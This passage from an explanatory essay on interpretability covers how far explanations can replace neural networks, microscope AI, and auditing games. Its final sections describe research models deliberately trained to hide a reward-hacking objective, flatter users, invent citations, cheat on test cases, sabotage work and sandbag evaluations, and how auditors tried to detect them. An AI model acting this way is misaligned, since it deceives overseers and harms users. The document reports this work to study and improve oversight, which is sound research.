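overlap = (sum of the smaller weight in each cell) / (sum of the larger weight in each cell)

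For example, a head might put weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the first two tokens of a text, while the program puts 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on the first three. The smaller of the two weights on each token add up to 0.8, and the larger ones add up to 1.2. The overlap is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 67%, although the program has put 80% of the attention in the right place.

The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, though the paper's appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%). By the same arithmetic, a program with 69% overlap puts about 82% of the attention in the right place, and one with 79% overlap puts about 88% there. BERT's heads were much harder to imitate.

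Hayes and colleagues then ran the decoder models with programs supplying the tables, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on the stories by as little as 16%. They could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a clear drop in performance on six multiple-choice benchmarks in subjects such as science and common sense. They conclude that their method can capture almost everything those heads do.

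The comparison with deletion weakens that conclusion. Deleting the same heads did about as well on the benchmarks as replacing them, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues think that the first heads they replaced are largely attention sinks, which put nearly all their attention on one token, often the first, and contribute very little. A program that always points to the first token describes such a head correctly, but an overseer learns almost nothing about the model from it. The researchers also used only 200 questions from each benchmark, so a fall of a few percentage points would be hard to detect.

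Perplexity is more sensitive, and by this measure the programs did contain real information. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, the programs had no advantage until about a quarter of the heads were replaced. Programs of the wrong kind were far worse than deletion, raising perplexity by more than 1,000% before the researchers had replaced a tenth of the heads.

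Even a perfect program of this kind would explain only which tokens a head attends to. A model with programs for all its heads would still be a neural network, because its own weights would determine what information each head takes from those tokens and how later layers use it.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

Each layer of a transformer also contains a block of ordinary neurons. Because one of these neurons may respond to several unrelated things, researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is an extra network that describes the model's activity at one point as a combination of a few features, then tries to rebuild the activity from that description. If x is the original activity, training minimises:

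(squared distance between x and the rebuilt x) + (a penalty for using many features)

Some versions have no penalty and keep only the k strongest features. An autoencoder might describe a few thousand numbers with about 60 active features chosen from a list of 16,000. Allowing more active features makes the copy more accurate but gives people more to read.

When researchers replace a language model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model predicts text less well. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the autoencoders miss in three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Earlier work had found that these errors hurt predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later researchers found that the errors hurt predictions about as much as more realistic changes, which moved the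 model's activity towards its activity on a different text.

The missing part might simply be features that the autoencoder has not learned yet, which a larger autoencoder would find. To investigate this, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the error from the original activity. The formula accounted for about half of the error. They called this half the linear part and the rest the nonlinear part.

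The linear part shrank in larger autoencoders, as one would expect if they were learning new features. But in the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly the same size across autoencoders with similar numbers of active features. When the researchers trained a new autoencoder on the nonlinear part alone, its reconstruction was less accurate and its features were harder to interpret. Relative to its size, the nonlinear part still affected the model's predictions as much as the linear part did.

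This suggests that building bigger autoencoders may not be enough to finish the explanation. The models seem to use something that does not break down into the kind of features that autoencoders extract. Some of it may be recoverable in other ways, since Engels and colleagues reduced the nonlinear part by using features from earlier in the model.

Software can calculate the size of the error for every token, because the error is the difference between two known lists of numbers. Larger autoencoders also tend to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. An overseer can therefore tell where an explanation is least complete, but not what is missing.

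### Anthropic's replacement models

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a model but does not explain how the model produced it. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders to use features to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input, so a transcoder can replace the block.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaced all of a model's neuron blocks at once with cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on each token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest had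 30 million features, of which 235 were active on each token, and an error of 21.7%.

With transcoders in place of its blocks, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The researchers tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The mismatch arises partly because errors build up across layers. Each transcoder receives slightly wrong activity from the layers before it, which it was not trained on. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives a match of about 50% for full replacement.

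A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns at their original values and add an error term to every block:

block's real output = transcoder's output + error term

The local model matches the original exactly, but only because the error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input, because another input has different error terms. Similarly, adding "decline applicant 9" to the loan rule makes it correct for that applicant without improving it for others.

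The researchers use the local model to draw a graph of which features influenced which others, then check the graph by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, some features computed the last digit while others estimated the size of the answer, and together they produced 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The graph included real parts of the method but was not complete enough to predict every result.

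### What the error terms hide

Error terms influence the features in a graph, but the graph cannot show where the error terms come from. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder had seen little text like this. An attacker who disguises a request may therefore also make the model's response harder for an overseer to explain.

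Fixing the attention patterns also hides how the model produces them. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered B. The graph traced this answer to features that respond to the text after "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

Even where the error terms are small, a transcoder may reach the right output through a different computation from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in a local replacement model and made the same changes in the original. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences grew over further layers, and the effects sometimes became very different in size.

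Cross-layer transcoders make some of these differences more likely because they can skip steps. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…", ordinary transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but the model may use the intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this problem on a toy model whose workings were known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but turned a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations. Training the transcoder to use few features, as is usual, encouraged this mistake.

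Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether researchers need transcoders for replacement. They kept only the most active neurons in each block, often around 50, and passed the result through a trained linear correction. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, even though the transcoders rebuilt the blocks' activity more accurately. So some of what transcoders capture makes little difference to what the model does, and a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an explanation will pass a replacement test.

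They also found that many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most models they tested, such features accounted for more than half of all feature activity. The other features were much less stable. When they trained a million-feature transcoder twice from different random starting values, only about 22,000 features appeared in both runs. If a feature disappears when someone repeats the training, an auditor has less reason to treat it as part of the model.

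The neurons are also an incomplete answer, because transcoders were much better at finding specific two-word phrases and neurons are easy to interpret only when they are strongly active. The linear correction makes the result harder to understand too. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the models in the study, it adds about 6.5 million unexplained numbers per layer.

Other researchers have begun to replace attention as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a substitute for attention layers that splits their work into smaller units people can study separately. According to *Llamascopium*, a software package from the Chinese research team OpenMOSS, the team introduced "complete replacement models", which combine transcoders with the new attention units, in February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable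 Attention* offers graphs made this way for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. These graphs can include the attention steps that Anthropic's 2025 method took as given, but a complete set of substitutes still has to reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

Most replacement tests use text similar to the text used to build the explanation. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested other inputs in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the last unmatched opening bracket. An attention head in the second layer does this.

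That head compares lists of 32 numbers. The researchers simplified the lists by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most, a common step in interpretability research. When they kept four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On patterns that had not appeared in training, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the network's abilities.

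Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. The researchers made the head put all its attention on the token it had given the most weight. The simplified model matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was right only about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. An overseer relying on the simplified model would have overestimated how well the network handled deep nesting.

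A similar gap appeared in larger models trained to predict Java code. Models with simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The match was worst for a head that helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying that head alone reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

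The researchers used small models and simplified only one part at a time. They suggest that replacing many parts together could widen the gap. Building the simplification from a wider range of inputs might narrow the gap, but an overseer can't collect examples of every kind of input a model will receive.

Part of the problem is that a signal's strength is a poor guide to its importance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept only the two strongest directions in its activity, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to improve. A summary of the strongest signals would have left out the hard feature, even though the network had learned it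 and could use it.

### Do the weak connections matter?

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, makes a more general argument against hoping for a complete explanation. Steiner says networks "leak" because many parts weakly influence many others, and these weak influences help the network succeed. Researchers start with the strong connections, which are the easiest to interpret, but smaller and smaller adjustments beneath them also contribute to the network's performance. A network is much larger than any description a person could follow, and training makes use of that extra size.

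Steiner's example is an image network that distinguishes cats from dogs. Researchers might understand how it detects curves, use this to explain how it detects noses, and eventually describe how noses and fur lead to an answer. But if they used that description to swap the network's representations of cats and dogs, Steiner expects the swap would work only under narrow conditions, because information would leak through connections the description left out. Steiner concludes that audits can find some faults, most easily the largest and most obvious, but cannot guarantee anything about what happens in the weak connections.

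Some invented numbers show how weak connections could be harmless in most tests and important in a few cases. Suppose that a neuron has one strong input that contributes 2 and a thousand weak ones that each contribute either 0.05 or −0.05. If the signs are random, the weak inputs mostly cancel, and their total is typically about:

0.05 × √1000 ≈ 1.6

If the weak signals all have the same sign, the total is 50, and the strong input hardly matters. Random test inputs would almost never produce this case, but an unusual input might give many of the weak signals the same sign, and an attacker could search for one that does. Gross and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their proofs about small transformers, where the worst combination of small errors was far larger than the actual error.

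The evidence from language models partly supports Steiner. The nonlinear part that sparse autoencoders miss does affect predictions. The company Guide Labs tried removing the unexplained 11% of Steerling-8B's scores and had to put it back. But many attention heads were nearly useless, at least on the benchmarks, and in the network that adds on a clock face, deleting the unexplained part improved performance. Researchers therefore have to test an unexplained part to learn whether it is important or just noise. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by removing most connections during training, but this takes a very large amount of computing power.

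Researchers can also answer Steiner by measuring how much the unexplained remainder matters, which they can do without understanding it. Replacement tests put a statistical limit on its effect, and the proofs by Gross and colleagues account for the worst effect it could have.

This is a good reply where the measured remainder is small and the inputs stay similar. It does not yet help much for whole language models. Replacing all the neuron blocks in the 18-layer model changed the answer in half of the test cases, and a limit of 50% rules out very little. Worst-case proofs work only for tiny networks. A statistical limit also does not cover inputs unlike those in the sample, and Friedman and colleagues found that simplified models go wrong on such inputs.

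Like Rudin's objection, Steiner's argument is stronger against promises of safety than against narrower claims. An overseer can test whether one feature influences refusals by changing it in the original model, as Ameisen and colleagues do, even if most of the model remains unexplained. But the overseer cannot conclude from this test that nothing else in the network affects refusals.

### The distance to full replacement

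No one can yet replace an entire current language model with its explanation. Hayes and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of some heads in models with at most about 3 billion parameters. Anthropic's transcoders replaced the neuron blocks of a small research model but left its attention heads in place. Both methods still need much of the original network to run.

People might not be able to understand even a perfect replacement. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's study, the main transcoders for Gemma 3 4B have about 262,000 features per layer, about 26 times the number of neurons in the blocks they replace (10,240 per layer). Only a small number of features are active at once, which helps someone studying a single answer. But understanding the whole model would require learning millions of features and how they affect one another.

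Transcoders are also harder to use on larger models. Most leading open models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many separate blocks of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend that a transcoder have at least four times as many features as the model has neurons. They consider this impractical with so many blocks and advise researchers not to use transcoders on such models.

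## Knowledge taken from networks and used by people

People may be able to learn something from a network and act on that knowledge themselves, even if nobody can turn the network into a program. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes a proposal of this kind called microscope AI. Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, suggested training a network to predict data and looking inside it to find out what it had learned. People would then use the findings to decide what to do, without deploying the network.

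Hubinger explains Olah's proposal by comparing it with Google Translate, which translates sentences. A microscope would give a linguist access to everything the translation network had learned about the languages. Tegmark and Omohundro also want to train networks without deploying them, but they would replace the network with a program extracted from it. In Olah's proposal, people can acquire the network's knowledge themselves and may use it for something the network was never trained to do.

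### The case for microscopes and the objections

Olah proposed microscopes as an alternative to agents, which are AI systems that act in the world. An agent with the wrong goal can do harm before anyone notices. A microscope takes no actions, and its users study patterns inside the network instead of relying on its answers. If researchers find a pattern that suggests a cause of some disease, they can test the idea in a laboratory before treating anyone. They may misread the network, but the test should catch many of their mistakes.

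Microscopes would probably lose to agents in open competition. A company that deploys its network benefits at once from everything the network has learned, while a company that only studies its network has to wait for people to find, understand and apply each piece of knowledge. Olah accepted this objection and put more hope in using interpretability to check systems before deployment. Hubinger describes two situations in which microscopes might still be competitive. Machine learning researchers might come to value understanding their models over beating benchmarks, or the leading group of developers might be so far ahead that it could move slowly. A lead would only give the group more time, for example to work out how to build safe agents.

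People may also be unable to understand what the most capable networks have learned, so a microscope would be hardest to use on the networks from which they could learn the most. Olah noticed that stronger image networks often had clearer concepts than weaker ones. He guessed that this trend would continue up to about human level, and that beyond it the concepts would stay precise but become alien to people.

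The proposal also assumes that a network which predicts the world well has learned how the world works. Olah once wrote that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) object that interpretability explains the model and not the world. They argue that a model can make excellent predictions without having learned the mechanisms that produce the data.

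### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good test of whether people can learn from a network that is much better than they are. It learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the network for ideas that human players lack.

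They represent a concept as a list of weights v, one for each number in a layer's activity z. The weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. They searched for concepts as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search, and looked for a concept that could explain the choice.
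3. They found other positions with the same concept and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves there. They then tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than patterns from human games.

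In the second step, they looked for the v with the smallest total size that satisfies:

v · z(chosen line, move t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, move t), for every move t

They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both filters. The earlier version of AlphaZero learned the remaining concepts efficiently. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played positions involving them at a level that AlphaZero had needed at least 10,000 rounds of ordinary training to reach.

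Schut and colleagues then taught 13 concepts to four grandmasters. A preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The players then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no name or description of the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

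| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, so White can later give up the queen and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

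The players improved in that they agreed with AlphaZero more often, but it is less clear that they had learned these particular concepts. Seeing several surprising solutions may have encouraged them to look for surprising moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers ruled out this kind of effect for the AI students by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they ran no such comparison with the grandmasters. The experiment also does not show how much looking inside the network added, since players had already learned from AlphaZero by studying its games.

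Anyone who wants to play as well as AlphaZero still needs it. After the lesson, the grandmasters chose a different move from AlphaZero's in more than half of the puzzles, and the preprint reports that they sometimes considered its move and rejected it. They also cannot search as many continuations as a computer. A player who has learned the concepts would therefore lose to a rival who ran the program, which is an example of the competition objection. But the lessons are useful in tournaments that ban computers, and the players would remember them even if someone deleted the network.

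### Formulas that can replace a network

In physics, a short formula can sometimes take over the network's work completely. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, extracted formulas from graph networks, which process a set of objects and the connections between them. For a group of moving particles, their network works in three steps:

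1. For every pair of particles, a small network computes a message, which is a list of numbers.
2. The graph network adds up the messages that each particle receives.
3. A second small network turns the total into the particle's acceleration.

The design resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which the sum of the forces on an object determines its acceleration. The researchers did not give the network the forces. After training, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe each small network separately. Their program combined and altered candidate formulas at random and kept the ones that were simple and accurate.

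Splitting the problem this way makes the search feasible. If each of two unknown functions has a billion candidate formulas, a program must search 10¹⁸ combinations to find both at once, but only two billion candidates if it can study them separately. When the researchers ran the search directly on the particle data, without a network, they got meaningless formulas that fitted badly.

The search also failed when the network could spread its messages over 100 numbers without restriction. The table shows how many of eight force laws the researchers recovered under different restrictions.

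| Restriction on the messages | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 |
| Penalty for messages that differ from random noise | 4 of 8 |
| Penalty for large numbers in the messages | 6 of 8 |
| Only as many numbers as the space has dimensions (two or three) | 8 of 8 |

The unrestricted networks usually predicted the particles' motion about as well as the others, so their accuracy did not show that the force laws would be much harder to extract from them.

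These laws were already known, so Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer. They used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter, and trained a graph network to predict how much denser than average the region around each halo is. The extracted formula is:

excess density = C₁ + S / (C₂ + C₃ × M)

S = sum over neighbouring halos of (C₄ + mass) / (C₅ + (C₆ × distance)^C₇)

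M is the halo's own mass, and C₁ to C₇ are constants fitted to the data. Heavy, nearby neighbours have the most influence, as one would expect from gravity. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one scientists had designed by hand.

In a further test, the researchers left the densest fifth of the halos out of training, extracted the formula again, and got the same form.

| | Average error on halos used in training | Average error on the denser halos |
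|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

A cosmologist can discard this network and use the formula, which is somewhat less accurate on familiar halos, much more accurate on unfamiliar ones, and short enough to print in a textbook. A microscope would also be most competitive in this case, since a rival who kept the network would have little advantage. But the formula, like Towell and Shavlik's DNA rules, would not help an overseer predict the network's errors.

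### Good predictions without the law

Researchers cannot extract a law that the network has not learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, but Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that applies to other problems too. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their transformer had learned this law.

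They trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, then used symbolic regression to find the formula behind its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to:

m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers tried five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which ignores both the distance and the other mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, speeds and positions.

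The transformer seems to have learned many separate rules of thumb that work for orbits. Vafa and colleagues tested how it adapted to a new task and did not examine its internal activity, so it might still contain something closer to Newton's law that the extra training did not use. But anyone who took its predictions as a sign of understanding and tried to learn about gravity from its answers would have got nonsense.

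Cranmer and colleagues had given their network part of the answer by making it add up influences between pairs of objects. Vafa and colleagues cite a later project that recovered Newton's law of gravity from a graph network that had Newton's laws of motion built in and was trained on orbits. Posner and colleagues conclude that developers have to encourage a model to organise its knowledge around mechanisms during training, because interpretability tools cannot add that organisation afterwards. Users of microscope AI may therefore need to know roughly what kind of law they are looking for before they train the network.

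### Biological findings checked against data

Biologists usually don't have a formula to compare with, so they must check what they find in a network against experiments or new patients. Posner and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders have found familiar concepts in models of proteins, such as the sites where other molecules bind. This shows that the tools can recover real biology, but biologists already knew about binding sites.

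Models of single cells have been less informative. These networks learn from measurements of which genes are active in a cell, and researchers hope that they also learn which genes control which others. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off features in two such networks, Geneformer and scGPT, recorded 96,892 effects on other features, and compared the results with experiments in which biologists had suppressed individual genes in real cells. The results from the networks matched the direction of change in real cells 56.4% of the time, compared with about half the time for random guessing.

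Kendiukhov concludes that the networks have learned which genes tend to be active together, not which ones cause changes in others. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, in which case suppressing one does nothing to the other. The links Kendiukhov found are causal inside the network, but a biologist who assumed they were also causal inside a cell would often be wrong. These networks contain little knowledge that people could extract to predict what happens when someone suppresses a gene, so the experiments remain necessary.

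In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a more promising result in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The paper analyzes Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network from the company Prima Mente. Pleiades reads DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente had used it to build a system for detecting Alzheimer's, trained on samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

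Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Goodfire expected the network to rely on these too. Probes showed that the network's activity contained information about both methylation and fragment length. To find out which the system used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the system's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

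The researchers then built a small classifier that does not use the network. They started with 2,478 measurements of fragment length in different regions of the genome and kept the 11 most consistently useful. They built similar classifiers from methylation and from the cell types the DNA came from, and tested all of them on 25 people from a separate study. The score in the table is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

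| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The combined classifier scored 0.51 on data about Parkinson's disease, so it may be detecting something specific to Alzheimer's. But the intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap widely, and 25 people are too few to show that either is better.

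Other laboratories can now test the idea without Pleiades because they can measure fragment lengths directly. Cancer researchers were already studying fragment length, so someone might have tried it for Alzheimer's anyway, but the network gave Goodfire a reason to try it first. Finding out whether a hospital could use the small classifier instead of the network would require a comparison on many more patients.

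Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how laboratories collected the samples and not the disease itself. If so, the finding would be worthless as biology, but anyone overseeing the network would learn from it that the diagnoses relied on an accident of the data, as the husky classifier relied on snow. They could then stop doctors from using the network.

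## Audits of models with planted flaws

In an auditing game, one group of researchers deliberately puts a flaw into a model, and a second group, which does not know what the flaw is, tries to find it. The second group's findings can then be checked against the known flaw. Goodfire had no such answer to check against when it traced its Alzheimer's diagnoses to fragment length. Because the auditors understand only part of the model, the game tests the second half of Rudin's dilemma, that an incomplete explanation gives no assurance about the rest of the model.

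*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an early version of these audits from OpenAI. One researcher alters an image network, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then tries to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah wanted tools that catch problems reliably rather than by luck, so that developers could discard a faulty model and train another. This plan assumed that the model was not actively deceiving the tools.

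An audit can aim at detection (something is wrong with the model), diagnosis (what is wrong, and when it shows) or assurance of absence (nothing is wrong). The rules of an auditing game determine which of these it tests. If the auditors know that every model has a flaw, the game tests diagnosis but cannot measure false alarms, which requires including sound models. If they have to pick the flawed model out of a pair, a correct choice counts as detection even when their reason for it is wrong. Any game covers only the flaws that somebody thought of planting.

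### A hidden objective and its successors

In March 2025, Anthropic published an audit of a language model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The audited model had learned to exploit the reward model's biases and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of auditors found the objective. Those three teams diagnosed a serious flaw in a model that nobody could fully explain. But four teams are too few to show how much interpretability added to ordinary questioning, and a team cannot repeat the audit once it knows the objective.

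AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that such agents could also uncover a planted hidden goal. AuditBench extends the approach to 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

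The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target in every run and had one extra tool in most. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if at least one described the planted behaviour. The tools marked "yes" in the table need access to the target's activations or weights.

| Extra tool | Needs internal access? | Success rate |
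|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | no | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the target more honest | yes | 22.3% |
| A second model writes openings for the target's answers | no | 51.6% |
| A second model gets the target to write the user's messages | no | 53.2% |
| A second model writes plain text for the target to continue | no | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools produce many varied prompts and collect the responses, without needing access to the target's internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on targets trained more strongly against admitting their flaws. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activity as a combination of features, made little difference overall.

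Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some of the models were biased against AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of the model, the auditor found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. The autoencoder had shown features related to AI governance, which prompted the auditor to ask about policy. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 of 16.

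In another case the auditor had the evidence but could not interpret it. The target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made the connection, and today's best models are much stronger than Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of what the tools reveal.

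The activation change meant to make targets more honest often led them to describe flaws they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these. AuditBench cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a flaw in a sound model, because every target has a planted flaw and the auditor always makes ten guesses.

### Training a model to describe its own flaw

Auditors with access to the weights can also train the model to report what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model. They then trained a single adapter (a small set of extra weights) that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new version of the model whose behaviour is unknown.

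On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the best tool that reads or changes activations. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best method of any kind, but in AuditBench's own results good prompting reached 58.0%, which leaves the adapter almost no lead.

They also tried the adapter on a copy of the hidden-objective model, which has 52 behaviours that all serve the goal of pleasing the reward model. Across 100 questions, the model described 16 of the behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never mentioned the goal. An overseer with this list could correct those 16 behaviours and still not know about the goal behind them, which might produce others.

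Self-reports can also be false. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested introspection adapters on seven other planted behaviours. The adapters missed some entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports, but it requires the data used to train the flaw into the model, which an outside auditor may not have.

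### Audits that include sound models

In January 2026, Anthropic tested whether its usual pre-release checks would catch a model that sabotages the company's work. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three saboteurs and two harmless models. The saboteurs deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mostly when working for Anthropic, but they were not trained to hide the sabotage. The audit covered only the models' behaviour. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model, and a researcher had two hours to examine the results.

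The researcher identified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The averages obscured clear examples of sabotage by the other two because even the harmless models behaved erratically. The researcher found these examples by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The researcher was more than 97% sure about each saboteur, but put the probability of sabotage for the harmless models only at "less than 50%", because they had also done some suspicious things. Reading outputs was therefore enough to detect and describe open sabotage, but not to rule out sabotage in the harmless models.

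*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit by the UK AI Security Institute in which the team that planted the flaw tried to beat the auditors. The flaw was sandbagging, which means scoring below one's real ability on a test and could let a model hide a dangerous skill from its developer. The team prepared two models that underperformed unless a hidden cue was present, and three harmless ones. It gave some models odd habits to confuse the auditors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

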